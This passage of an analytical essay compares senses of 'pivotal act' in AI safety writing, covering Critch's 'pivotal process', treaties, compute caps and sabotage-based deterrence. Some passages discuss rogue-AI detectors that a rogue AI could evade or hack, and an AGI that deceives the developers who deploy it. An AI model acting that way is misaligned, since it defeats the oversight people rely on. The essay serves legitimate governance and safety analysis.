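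However, the entry is inconsistent about whether a pivotal act must involve powerful AI. It says that the human attack on a single lab, which involves no powerful AI, might be a pivotal act in the term's typical use.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the essayist Joe Carlsmith also makes AI part of the meaning. He describes a pivotal act as using AI systems to do something that drastically improves the situation with respect to AI safety. He worries that the idea of one discrete act is misleading, because a very large number of people and AI systems might each do something to improve safety without any single action making a dramatic difference. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". This criticism applies to those who picture a single act by a single lab, but Arbital's definition allows for a combined effort if the combination has a drastic effect.

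A few days earlier, Carlsmith (2025) had written about delay in a way that avoids the confusion Arnold complained of. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* uses "waystation" for an intermediate goal, such as a global pause on frontier AI development, safe access to AI systems that can do alignment research, or the ability to copy a human brain in a computer. People who reach a waystation still have to plot a path from there to a good outcome, and with a good waystation, it is clear why that path has become much easier. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders favour a global pause followed by enhancing human intelligence, so that the enhanced people can work on alignment. This proposal includes a plan for what to do after the delay, and calling a delay a "waystation" reminds people to ask for such a plan.

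People still use the older term. In August 2025, Otto Barten published a LessWrong post titled "We should think about the pivotal act again", which refers to the pivotal act as though there were only one. In May 2026, a post on using brain-computer interfaces to enhance cognition linked to Arnold's explanation of what the term was supposed to mean, almost four years after he wrote it.

The table sets these usages side by side. "Open" means that the usage sets no condition.

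| Source | Date | Who acts | Force | AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | 2015, revised 2021 | Open | Open | Open | Settles a win or drastically raises its probability |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky | September 2021 | The first actor or actors to build AGI | Open | AGI performs the act | Keeps the world from being destroyed once many actors have AGI |
| *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (the kind Critch attacks) | April 2022 | One AGI developer | Required, though not violence | AGI | Shuts down all other AGI projects |
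| *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (the usage Arnold rejects) | June 2022 | Open | Open | Open | Delays AGI by a few years or decades |
| *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* | June 2022 | A single agent | Open | Open | Moves humanity onto a safer path |
| *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* | November 2023 | Open | Open | Open | Ends the existential danger and leaves humanity able to flourish |
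| *What are "pivotal acts"?* (typical use) | Undated | One actor | Open | Powerful AI, though one example has none | Aims to reduce the risk significantly, usually by delay |
| Carlsmith, *AI for AI safety* | March 2025 | Open | Open | AI performs the act | Drastically improves AI safety |

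## "Pivotal outcome" and "pivotal process" as Andrew Critch defined them

Someone who read only Critch's April post might have concluded that he opposed any drastic change in humanity's course. In June he corrected this. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* says that humanity as a whole should still make a large change of direction in order to become safer. Critch objects to trying to get the whole change from one act by one agent. He therefore separates the change itself from the way people bring it about:

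- A *pivotal outcome* is a changed state of the world that puts humanity on a safer path.
- A *pivotal act* is one way of reaching it, in which a single "agent-like entity" does everything. The entity could be a person, an institution or an AI system.
- A *pivotal process* is another way of reaching it, in which several institutions or states each do a part.

Critch sets no threshold for an outcome to count as pivotal. He writes of a "safer" path in some places and a "safe" one in others, but a future with a 40% chance of extinction is safer than one with a 60% chance without being safe. He does say that the change must be large, so not every improvement counts.

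Critch uses "pivotal process" as short for "pivotal distributed process", and "distributed" is the important word. A pivotal act and a pivotal process differ in who does the work, not in how long it takes. If one company spent twenty years rebuilding the world's computer networks, Critch's terms would make that an act, because one institution did it all, though most people would call it a process. If ten states each switched on their part of a shared system on the same afternoon, that would be a process.

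### The AI immune system

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, has become far more secure. A network of machines also physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI, using electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that disable electronics).

Critch would call it a pivotal act if a single institution imposed this system on the world. He would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies separately carried out different parts of the change, such as designing the emitters, building them and installing them in various jurisdictions.

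He had already approved of something similar in April. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* accepts the idea that humanity should develop the capability to destroy hardware quickly in emergencies, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet, but rejects the idea that the teams developing AGI should be the ones who plan to build that capability. Critch's June terms make the same distinction more generally, between what the world needs and who should provide it.

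Critch asks readers to assume that the immune system would be pivotal, and admits that it would need many more details and improvements before it could do the job. The example therefore shows that two routes could lead to the same outcome, but not that either would make humanity safe. Critch says that a process would be safer and more practical to aim for than an act, but he does not predict that states and companies would manage to cooperate.

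Several commenters did not grant the assumption. Yudkowsky asked who would enforce the system, and others discussed whether it could detect a rogue AI at all. One of them worked through four possibilities:

1. The detectors are imprecise and quick to react, so they shut down every computer.
2. They are imprecise and slow to react, so a rogue AI goes unnoticed.
3. They are precise and nobody ever updates them. Their designers would then have had to get a very difficult task right without the newest AI techniques, and without testing the detectors on the newest AI.
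4. They are precise because people keep updating them, which gives a rogue AI many more places to attack. It could, for example, hack the developers who write the updates.

Another commenter, whose career was building hardware and software systems, was more hopeful about protecting the monitoring computers from hackers, but doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour. The commenter also pointed out that a detector can miss a rogue AI without being hacked.

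These are good reasons to doubt that the immune system would be enough, but they don't count against the distinction between routes, because Critch could replace the immune system with any outcome that would be enough.

A harder question to set aside, from the same exchange, is what the system would do if it were in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia. Somebody has to decide, and who decides probably depends on who built the system. A company that built it alone might control every emitter in the world. If several states had built it, each might control only the emitters on its own territory. The equipment could be identical in both cases, but different parties would hold power. Who holds power is also part of the state of the world, so the two routes lead to the same outcome only if we describe the outcome without mentioning who is in charge.

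### The number of actors and their consent

Critch's two routes differ both in how many actors there are and in whether everyone involved has agreed. In one, a single institution imposes the immune system without anyone else's agreement, while in the other, states and companies each choose to contribute a part. To find out which difference matters, we need cases that differ in only one of these respects.

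Two AI labs could secretly agree to destroy everyone else's AI hardware, with one designing tiny machines for the purpose and the other releasing them. If the plan worked and left humanity safer, it would seem to be a pivotal process, since neither lab did it alone. But the hardware's owners would not have consented, and they would have as much reason to fear two labs as one. Both labs would also need employees willing to attack other companies. Critch can hardly have wanted to recommend this. His April post criticised plans in which an institution uses AGI against its rivals or leaves that to an ally, and the criticism would also apply here.

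If every state in the world gave one international agency a mandate to build and run the immune system, whether this was a pivotal act would depend on which of Critch's descriptions one used. At the start of the June post, he describes a pivotal act as one that comes from a single agent-like entity, and he lists institutions among these, so the agency would be carrying out a pivotal act. But when he applies the term to the immune system, he writes of an institution that "imposed" it "on its own". An agency with a mandate from every state would not be imposing anything, and would be acting only partly on its own, so it would not fit this second description.

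| | The others consent | The others do not consent |
|---|---|---|
| **One actor** | An agency builds the immune system with a mandate from every state | One lab destroys all its rivals' hardware |
| **Several actors** | States and companies each build a part of the immune system | Two labs conspire to destroy everyone else's hardware |

Critch's arguments are about the top-right and bottom-left cases in this table. He doesn't discuss the other two cases, but some of his remarks suggest what he would say about them.

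Critch's most informative remark is a comment he wrote under the April post. A reader had suggested that plans for dealing with AI trade technical ability against political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability could build a perfect AI in a basement without anyone's cooperation, while someone with unlimited political ability could do without the technology. Critch liked this and said he had considered writing another post on a related trade-off, between "unilaterally maximizing (altruistic) utility" and "multilaterally preserving coordination boundaries and consent norms". He thought technical ability contributes more to the first and political ability more to the second.

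In this comment, Critch pairs acting alone with maximising, and acting together with preserving consent, so he doesn't fully separate the number of actors from consent either. But he wants to balance good results against boundaries and consent, and he treats acting alone or together only as the usual way of pursuing each. He also writes of a "pareto boundary", the set of options where nobody can get more of one good without giving up some of the other. This suggests that he sees consent as very valuable, but as something people may have to weigh against results rather than as a veto.

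Political ability can't simply stand in for consent, as the reader's example shows. A head of state who cures ageing, leads his party to take over the world and becomes its absolute ruler would have immense political ability, but most of his subjects might never have agreed to his rule.

Critch also revised the April post's reference to "legitimate" global regulatory efforts after a reader complained that the word blurred several claims together. The reader compared it to calling a COVID test illegitimate, which could mean that it doesn't work, that it has bad side effects or that the regulator hasn't approved it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback. To explain what he meant by legitimacy, he changed the phrase to regulatory efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors".

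Two other passages in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* show that neither is an absolute requirement. Critch says his argument does not rule out giving an institution the job of preparing to shut down runaway technologies, so he does not object to a single institution merely because it is single. His list of emergencies under Idea A also includes "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely". Such a nation would presumably not agree to have its hardware destroyed, so he does not require the consent of everyone affected.

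Critch doesn't say whose consent counts, or whether agreeing to a general rule in advance is enough. All governments could agree to an immune system while the companies that own the computers object to it. People could also agree to a general rule and then object when somebody applies it to them.

Critch's objections probably have more to do with consent than with the number of actors. A lab that plans to attack its competitors frightens them because they have not agreed to what it will do, and the lab needs "villains" on its staff for the same reason. The agency in the example would avoid most of these problems if it had a mandate from everyone. If consent is the main concern, "imposed change" would have been a clearer name than "pivotal act" for what he opposes.

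But the number of actors also matters to him for a reason other than consent. In June he agrees with Yudkowsky that anything able to stop every other AGI must be powerful, so it can't be safe just by being weak. He concludes that it is dangerous for "a single locus of action" to bring about a pivotal outcome alone. Our imaginary agency would still be a single locus. If it relied on an AGI that was secretly pursuing other aims, a mandate from every government would not protect anybody. That is a reason to divide the power among several actors even when all of them would willingly give it to one.

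Critch says another advantage of a process is that it can happen in pieces, without changing the whole world at once. This is true of many processes, but the agency could also install its emitters one country at a time over thirty years. The advantage comes from gradual change, which one actor can provide as well as many, with or without consent.

Critch mixed several considerations together, so readers found it hard to say exactly what he was against. One commenter on the June post took him to be objecting to strategies outside the Overton window, and invited others to suggest a better description of the undesirable property.

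### When a process contains a pivotal act

Critch says a pivotal process can reach a pivotal outcome without any one institution carrying out a pivotal act. Whether that is true of a given process depends on what counts as an act and how many actors take part.

Suppose the immune system works if at least five of eight states install emitters, and fails otherwise. If exactly five states install them, each of the five is decisive, because the system would have failed had any one of them stayed out. If all eight install them, none is decisive, because the other seven would have been enough.

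Critch describes a pivotal act as one that is *sufficient* to move humanity onto a safer path. When exactly five states join, each state's contribution is necessary but not sufficient, so by his definition neither process contains a pivotal act. This avoids the odd conclusion that the first process contains five pivotal acts and the second contains none, even though the eight states did the same kind of thing as the five.

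Arbital's definition can give a different result, because an act can meet it by drastically raising the probability of a win. For simplicity, this example treats a working immune system as a win. One of the eight states does not yet know what the others will do. If each of the other seven has an independent chance *p* of joining, this state makes the difference only when exactly four of them join, which has probability 35*p*⁴(1 − *p*)³.

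| Chance that each other state joins | Chance of success if this state stays out | Chance of success if it joins | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 50% | 27 points |
| 90% | 97.4% | 99.7% | 2.3 points |

An increase of 27 percentage points could reasonably count as drastic, but an increase of about two points could not, since Arbital says that a card that raises the odds from 50% to 51% is not pivotal. The state installs the same emitters in either case. So in Arbital's sense, a process is more likely to contain pivotal acts when its success is in doubt than when nearly everyone is expected to join.

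A process could also begin with a pivotal act. In April, Critch suggested that a company could demonstrate surprising AI capabilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and that these outsiders could then help bring in regulation. If such a demonstration changed the minds of governments that would otherwise have done nothing, it might drastically raise humanity's chances. It would then be a pivotal act in Arbital's sense, carried out by a single company without force, but not in Critch's sense, because it would achieve nothing unless the governments acted.

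When all eight states join, no single state is decisive, but any four together are, because only four would remain without them. So it is also unclear whether four states that always act as a bloc should count as four actors or as one.

### How many acts, and how many agents?

Philosophers have long noticed that events alone don't settle how many acts took place. In her 1957 book on intention, Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man moving his arm up and down. He is also working a pump, filling a house's water tank and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people inside. Anscombe argues that he is performing one action, which we can describe in four ways. Similarly, a lab that released its machines, destroyed its rivals' hardware and ended the race to AGI might have done one thing or three, depending on who described it.

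A single description can also cover many actions, which is why Mayer, in *Pivotal Acts might Not Be What You Think they are*, could count a series of small actions as a pivotal act. Mayer would often use "act" for what Critch calls a "process" and contrasts with an act.

Counting agents is no easier, because Critch treats an institution as a single agent even though it may employ thousands of people who disagree with each other. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a similar usage in their 2011 book on group agency. They argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals as a body and acts on them fairly consistently.

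This would help Critch with the two labs. If they have one plan and one chain of command, they count as a single agent, and what they do is a pivotal act. But the same reasoning applies to states. Eight governments that each decide separately to install emitters are eight agents. If they set up a council that adopts a common policy and gives orders, the council may be one agent. An immune system would probably need something like a council to decide when to fire, so a process with many participants could end by creating a single powerful actor.

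The important question about these cases is who could have stopped the change, and we can answer it without settling how many acts or agents there were. Either of the two labs could have stopped the attack by refusing to cooperate, but the people they attacked could not. In the case where all eight states installed emitters, any four of them together could have prevented the system from working. These answers stay the same whether we call the change an act or a process, and whether we count a bloc as one actor or four. They are also closer to Critch's concern with consent than a count of institutions is.

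### Small shifts and sharp lines

Kulveit also objected to the original term partly because, as he wrote in a comment on Critch's June post, the definition of "pivotal acts" explicitly rules out considering certain kinds of change. One of his examples is a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers per year to take safety seriously. Another is a class of small shifts that would together move the world to a different equilibrium.

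As a statement about Arbital's definition, this is too strong. Under the definition, a small improvement isn't pivotal, but many small improvements added together can be. If Kulveit's process reached a different fifth of the developers every year, it would reach all of them in five years. That large change would be pivotal if it drastically raised the chance of a good future.

He has a stronger point about how people apply the definition. Someone who asks of each proposal separately whether it is pivotal could reject every part of a process that would have succeeded as a whole. Arbital's warning about contributions to large pools makes this more likely, since each part may well look like one small input among many. One participant in the thread under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* suggested asking instead whether a plan could belong to a "constellation of plans" that might work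 together. Whether small shifts add up to safety is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

Kulveit also thinks that one sharp line leads to others. He complained in that thread that people start with pivotal acts, then divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform them and weak ones that can't, and then divide the tools for studying AI by which kind of system they work on. His post *Continuity Assumptions* describes a "Discrete World" in which weak and pivotal acts are separate categories, as are weak and strong systems. There, what people learn on one side of the boundary usually doesn't carry over to the other. Arbital does go from classifying acts to classifying systems. It suggests thinking of an "advanced agent" as one with enough cognitive ability to cause an astronomically significant event, so if the definition of the event is sharp, the definition of the agent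 will be too.

Critch's terms suit Kulveit's picture better, because the world could reach a pivotal outcome by many small steps. But they may not fit it completely, because Critch describes states and companies that deliberately put the parts of a change in place, while Kulveit is also interested in forces such as the profit motive. He expects that, as AI becomes more powerful, developers will do some alignment work because it improves their products, though he doesn't claim that this will be enough. He thinks such forces could grow strong enough to make the world safe without any event that people recognise as important at the time. The world would then have reached a pivotal outcome without a pivotal act. It is less clear that it would have gone through a pivotal process, since many of the people responsible would have been trying only to improve their products.

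## Whether government action, treaties and other multilateral measures count as pivotal acts

Governments are harder to classify than companies. A government is a single institution, so Critch can count it as one agent, but it can also be one of many signatories to a treaty. It can use force lawfully at home and unlawfully abroad, and most of what it might do about AI requires no AI. Five cases show how much the senses of "pivotal act" differ. We can use *original* for Arbital's sense, *forcible-shutdown* for the one Critch attacked in April, *single-actor* for the one he adopted in June, and *delay* for the loose one Arnold rejected.

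### A world government that monitors technology

Arbital lists a "unified world government with powerful monitoring regime for 'dangerous' technologies" as a borderline case of an *astronomically significant* event, a category that includes disasters. So Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a government would make a large difference to the distant future. For it to be a pivotal act, the difference would also have to be good.

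He gives no reason for the verdict, but his other examples suggest one. He lists an AGI that prevents all hostile superintelligences, even if only for a time, as a potential pivotal act. Nothing in the definition would justify treating a world government differently if it achieved the same thing. But his example of a government describes an institution that monitors a technology, without specifying a result as the AGI example does. Monitoring a technology doesn't stop anyone from developing it. The government would also have to recognise dangerous projects, find and close all of them, and keep doing so for as long as necessary.

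In the card analogy, the same government could have very different effects. Making AI research 1% slower would only slow the dealer. Holding off dangerous AI for a century while researchers solved the alignment problem would greatly raise the share of red aces, which is pivotal. Banning advanced AI forever would remove all the aces, which is significant but not clearly good. "Borderline" is a sensible label for a description that fits all three cases. The other borderline item on the list, a gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120, also leaves the outcome open, because people would be better at dealing with the problem but might still fail to do so.

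A world government that closed every dangerous project would perform a pivotal act in the single-actor sense, because it is one institution. But if the world's states had founded it by agreement, Critch would presumably call the founding a pivotal process, so the same history could contain a pivotal process followed by a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky suspected that Critch's own example involved something like this. When Critch proposed the AI immune system, Yudkowsky asked him about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters and monitor every computer. He asked what violence it would inflict on countries that refused to be monitored, and whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. If it did not, it would not count as pivotal in the original sense, because a permanent tyranny is not a win. It might still count in the single-actor sense, because *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal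 processes* requires only a safer path, and people can be safe from extinction under a terrible government.

The forcible-shutdown sense would not normally apply, because a government can inspect laboratories without having an AGI. One commenter on Critch's June post proposed a version that comes closer, in which the first human uploaded to a computer becomes an "AI tzar" and controls all other AI development through extensive surveillance.

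### One state that stops all the others with its own AGI

Suppose a state develops AGI, uses it to permanently disable every other AGI project, and then takes the time it needs to do things safely. This is a pivotal act in all four senses, because it drastically raises the odds of a good future, a single AGI developer shuts down its rivals by force, one institution does all of it, and it delays dangerous AI by years. Two people who both have this example in mind could use "pivotal act" in different senses for a long time without noticing.

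If the state in this story disables its rivals but its own AGI then kills everybody, the state has carried out a pivotal act in the forcible-shutdown sense but not in the original one. The same is true if it uses its position to rule the world badly for ever. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence might use AI surveillance to build an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

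Their paper also discusses a real proposal of roughly this kind. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this the monopoly strategy and reject it. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site, that rivals could attack it, and that China would not wait to learn whether the United States was about to dominate it or lose control of the superintelligence. They expect extreme escalation as the typical outcome. If they are right, the project would be a failed attempt at a pivotal act in the original sense. A supporter who expected it to succeed could call it pivotal, but the two sides would then be disagreeing about how China would respond, not about what the term means.

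A state can also use force, in Critch's sense, in some places and not in others. It may violate no norms of property or communication when it closes laboratories in its own country by law, but it violates property norms if it sends hackers or tiny robots into laboratories abroad. It also violates state boundaries, which Critch added in June to the things that a lab trying to burn the world's GPUs would have to ignore.

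### A treaty among the major powers

A treaty in which the major powers agree to halt frontier AI could count as a pivotal act in the original sense, but not in the single-actor sense. Arbital's definition doesn't specify the number of actors, so the treaty is a pivotal act if it drastically raises the chance of a good future. Critch would call the same treaty a pivotal process, because several states each do a part of it.

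Wentworth used "pivotal act" in a way that fits Arbital's original sense but not the sense Critch adopted in June, in which "multilateral pivotal act" is a contradiction. In the discussion of Critch's April post, Wentworth wrote that Critch had listed the problems with aiming for a "unilateral pivotal act" but had never compared them with the problems of aiming for a "multilateral pivotal act". He described a multilateral act as getting all the major governments "to jointly implement an actually-effective pivotal act". "Actually-effective" is redundant in Arbital's sense, since an ineffective act is not pivotal.

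The phrase caused no trouble at the time. Critch had not yet published the term "pivotal process", and his reply objected that Wentworth was considering the consequences of the act but not those of intending it. He also limited his complaint to "invasive" pivotal acts. But a reader who learned the term from Wentworth and later heard that Critch was against pivotal acts would conclude that he was against governments acting together, which he in fact supports.

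Yudkowsky's own usage allows for Wentworth's. In the 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that "the first actor or actors" to build AGI would have to do something with it, so he did not assume there would be only one actor.

A treaty is not a pivotal act in the forcible-shutdown sense, because no AGI developer is shutting down its rivals. It is a pivotal act in the delay sense if it holds for some years, regardless of what the signatories do with that time.

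### National regulation added piece by piece

A country might begin by requiring developers to report large training runs, then require safety tests, then licences, and finally cap the size of models. No single one of these laws would drastically raise humanity's chances, but all of them together might, unless developers elsewhere carried on as before.

But developers elsewhere probably would continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next actor would likely catch up in a couple of years. If these rough figures from late 2025 are even nearly right, a complete national ban, the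 strictest regulation one country could impose, would not count as a pivotal act even in the delay sense.

National rules might have a larger effect if other countries copied them. The result would then come from several states, and Critch would call it a process. Which law, if any, was the pivotal act would also be hard to say. A reader of Critch's June post raised this problem with a smaller example, in which a comment on LessWrong shifts the discussion and eventually, through many further steps, leads humanity to solve the alignment problem. The reader asked whether there was a pivotal act and, if so, which step it was.

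In the original sense, a pivotal act has to raise the probability of a win drastically. The comment hardly raises it at all when its author posts it, so it isn't pivotal, even though every necessary step in the chain seems to qualify with hindsight. The same goes for a minor law that happens to start a chain of imitation. A law that ten other governments had already promised to copy might be pivotal, because it would greatly raise the odds of a win on the day it passed.

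Slow regulation by one state would not count as a pivotal act in the single-actor sense, because one country's rules are unlikely to be enough. Its slowness would not disqualify it, since one institution would have done all of it. It also doesn't count in the forcible-shutdown sense, because regulators don't need AGI and Critch recommends regulation instead of a forcible shutdown.

### An emergency power to destroy hardware

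Critch's April post, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, separates two proposals about the same equipment:

- *Idea A* (for "alright") is that humanity should develop ways of destroying computer hardware quickly in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulse devices that people could deploy widely and at short notice.
- *Idea B* (for "bad") is that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build them.

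He agrees with Idea A because it is much better to stop a runaway AI by disabling its hardware than by using explosives or "brainwashing campaigns", which would harm many other people. He rejects Idea B partly because an AGI sent to invade other people's property might be deceiving the makers who sent it, and partly because merely having the plan would frighten other companies into racing.

Idea A is hard to classify because it says "humanity" should build the devices without specifying who would do so. One commenter objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and asked what use it is to call something the United Nations' job if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. The objection was about feasibility, but who acts also matters for the definitions. A UN agency that held all the devices would be a single actor, whereas if twenty states each held their own, using them would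 be part of a process.

A capability is also different from an act, so whether building the devices would be pivotal is a separate question from whether using them would be. Each successful use might save everyone alive, but all the other AGI projects would continue. In the card analogy, somebody takes back one black ace after the dealer has turned it over, and the dealing continues.

Whether building the devices is pivotal in the original sense therefore depends on how often people would need them. Suppose that the devices work 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, and that nothing else would save humanity. If ten AGIs get loose before researchers solve the alignment problem, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is a drastic improvement on no chance at all. If a hundred get loose, the chance falls to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Devices that work 99%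 of the time would raise the chance of surviving a hundred to about 37%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same devices could be pivotal if few AGIs get loose and nearly useless if many do.

Idea A also shows that the delay sense is not simply a wider version of the original one. If people used the devices only on AIs that had escaped, the devices might save humanity without delaying AGI at all, because everyone else could carry on developing AI as fast as before.

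Even Idea B does not quite match the forcible-shutdown sense if the developer keeps the devices for emergencies, but it does match if the developer plans to have its AGI use them against every rival.

Critch's emergencies include reckless AGI development by a state, which makes Idea A harder to accept. The commenter who built hardware professionally doubted that anyone could make a "pulse emitter", and thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would in practice be a warhead on a missile. If so, acting on a false alarm would mean launching a missile at a harmless data centre, possibly in another country.

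| Case | Original | Forcible-shutdown | Single-actor | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world government monitors dangerous technology | Borderline; yes if it reliably stops dangerous AI and people use the time well | No, unless it uses an AGI of its own | Yes, if it makes humanity safer | Yes, if it gains some years |
| One state uses its AGI to stop all others | Yes, if the result is good and lasts | Yes | Yes, if it makes humanity safer | Yes |
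| The major powers halt frontier AI by treaty | Yes, if it drastically raises the odds | No | No; Critch would say "process" | Yes, if it holds for some years |
| One country adds regulations piece by piece | Not law by law; perhaps as a whole, if others follow | No | Probably not, because it is not enough | Only if others follow |
| Idea A: humanity holds an emergency shutdown power | Yes, if it works often enough | No | Depends on who holds it | Not necessarily |
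| Idea B: an AGI developer holds it | Yes, if it works often enough and the developer uses it well | Only if the developer uses its AGI to close every rival | Yes, if one developer's devices are enough | Not necessarily |

### Whether AI has to do it

Only the forcible-shutdown sense requires AI. Two claims of Yudkowsky's probably encouraged the belief that every pivotal act does.

One is his 2021 remark to Ngo about acts that would keep the world from being destroyed: "no such human-doable act apparently exists so far as I can tell". The phrase "so far as I can tell" implies that he had looked for such an act and found none, and he could have missed one.

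The other claim is from *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that there are no pivotal weak acts. A "pivotal weak act", as he describes it, would have to meet three conditions:

1. An AGI could do it while still being too weak to be dangerous.
2. It would be powerful enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later.
3. People could not already do it today without AI.

A treaty fails the third condition for a pivotal weak act, because governments can sign treaties without an AGI. So even if Yudkowsky is right that no pivotal weak acts exist, it doesn't follow that a treaty can't be pivotal. That conclusion requires the claim he made to Ngo.

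In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also says that people cannot solve the problem now because they face other actors who are about as powerful as they are and do not want it solved. That obstacle would shrink if the American and Chinese governments came to want a halt, since the remaining opponents would be much weaker than those seeking one. There might then be a pivotal act that humans could carry out, without any change in the meaning of "pivotal".

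Yudkowsky treated the question as open to evidence. He told Ngo that if proofs alone were enough for some act that saved the world, building a theorem-proving AI would take priority over all other research. Arbital makes a similar point about the proof oracle.

Other people made the prediction part of what the terms meant. One commenter on the June post thought Critch should argue that humanity could carry out a pivotal process "before a unilateral AGI-assisted pivotal act is possible". This commenter took an act to be something done with AGI and a process to be something that came before it. Critch doesn't define either term by timing, and states could also use AI in a process, for instance to design the emitters in his immune system.

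### Two proposals from 2025

Real proposals are less clear-cut than the five cases. Two of the most detailed appeared in 2025. One is a draft agreement by Scher and his co-authors on MIRI's technical governance team. It starts from the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. In the other, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter each other from racing by threatening sabotage, on the model of nuclear deterrence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

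| | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Deterrence by sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A coalition that the United States and China lead, and that as many states as possible join | Each rival state for itself |
| What they stop | Large training runs, research that leads towards superintelligence, and unmonitored clusters of AI chips | Any state's bid for AI dominance, including projects that risk losing control of an AI |
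| How they enforce it | Inspections, intelligence work, whistleblowers, export controls and sanctions, then stronger measures | Espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, then wider hostilities |
| How long it lasts | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades | A temporary standoff, not meant to last for decades |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The MIRI draft gives much more detail on what a halt would have to cover, and those details affect whether the halt would be more than a delay.

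It measures training runs in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ of them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and coalition authorities monitor them. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

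Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running continuously, they would take two years to reach the upper limit at full speed, or four years at the more typical half speed. Someone cheating with unmonitored chips would therefore make slow progress.

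That calculation holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unrestricted run of 10²² operations would match what a run of 10²⁴ produces at the start, and sixteen chips could finish it in about a week. This would not be dangerous at once, but algorithms would keep improving until consumer computers were a threat. A commenter on Critch's April post had claimed that any rule able to make AGI hard to build would amount to a ban on computers, or at least on programming, and this might eventually become true if research is not restricted.

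So the draft also bans the research, though its writers say they dislike the ban. The agreement would be a pivotal act in the delay sense even without this ban, but it could count in the original sense only if the ban made the halt last long enough.

Scher and colleagues write in terms of arms control rather than pivotal acts, so this classification is an inference from the terms of their draft agreement. Whether the agreement is pivotal in the original sense depends on what people would do during the halt. The draft suggests ending the halt once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving such problems and experts agree that the methods work. These conditions make the halt less likely to end too soon than a fixed date would. But the draft offers no method of solving alignment, and Scher and colleagues admit that a secret project could defeat the agreement before alignment is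 solved. Someone who expects alignment research to fail even if it has decades should conclude that the agreement is not pivotal.

In Critch's terms, the plan is a pivotal process. Its executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could take the initiative only when both agreed. The plan also starts with modest transparency measures and builds up in stages, which is the piecemeal change Critch hoped for.

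The coalition would deny AI chips to countries that refuse to join, and members would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop those countries from developing superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members could turn to other means of disrupting the work. Like a pivotal act in the forcible-shutdown sense, the coalition aims to leave no rival project running anywhere, by force if necessary, but many governments would be acting, and they would do so without an AGI.

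Deterrence by sabotage is even harder to classify. In their paper's answers to readers' questions, Hendrycks and colleagues use "pivotal act" for one actor melting the world's GPUs, and contrast their own proposal with it. Elsewhere they use "pivotal" only in its everyday sense, as when they call AI pivotal for national security. The contrast with their proposal is fair in terms of the number of actors, since it takes at least two states to maintain the threat of sabotage. No single attack would make the world safe, because the victim could rebuild and other states could continue their own AI projects, so the proposal relies on a standing threat to hold everyone back.

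But nobody has to consent to the standoff. The paper presents this as an advantage, because states only need to understand their situation, without lengthy negotiations. The methods are also much like the ones Critch listed as forcible in April: cyber sabotage, physical sabotage and threats. He counted the fear that such plans cause among their drawbacks, whereas this proposal relies on fear to keep each state from racing. The standoff could count as a pivotal process if the term covers any change that several states bring about, but not if those states must also respect each other's consent. The "joint off-switches" that Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a way to steady the standoff would, however, come close to a shared version of Idea A.

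The size of the effect is uncertain too. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence while states agree on inspections and other ways to verify what their rivals are doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes the standoff as slowing both sides, but gives reasons to doubt that it would be stable. Better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, and if AI projects also became resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain. A standoff that collapsed within a year or two would not be a pivotal act even in the delay sense.

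Neither proposal needs an AGI to carry it out. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but that governments do not yet have the will. If they are right, humans could hold off superintelligence themselves, and Yudkowsky's problem in 2021 was that he could not find a group of people both able and willing to do it.

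### Three questions that decide the cases

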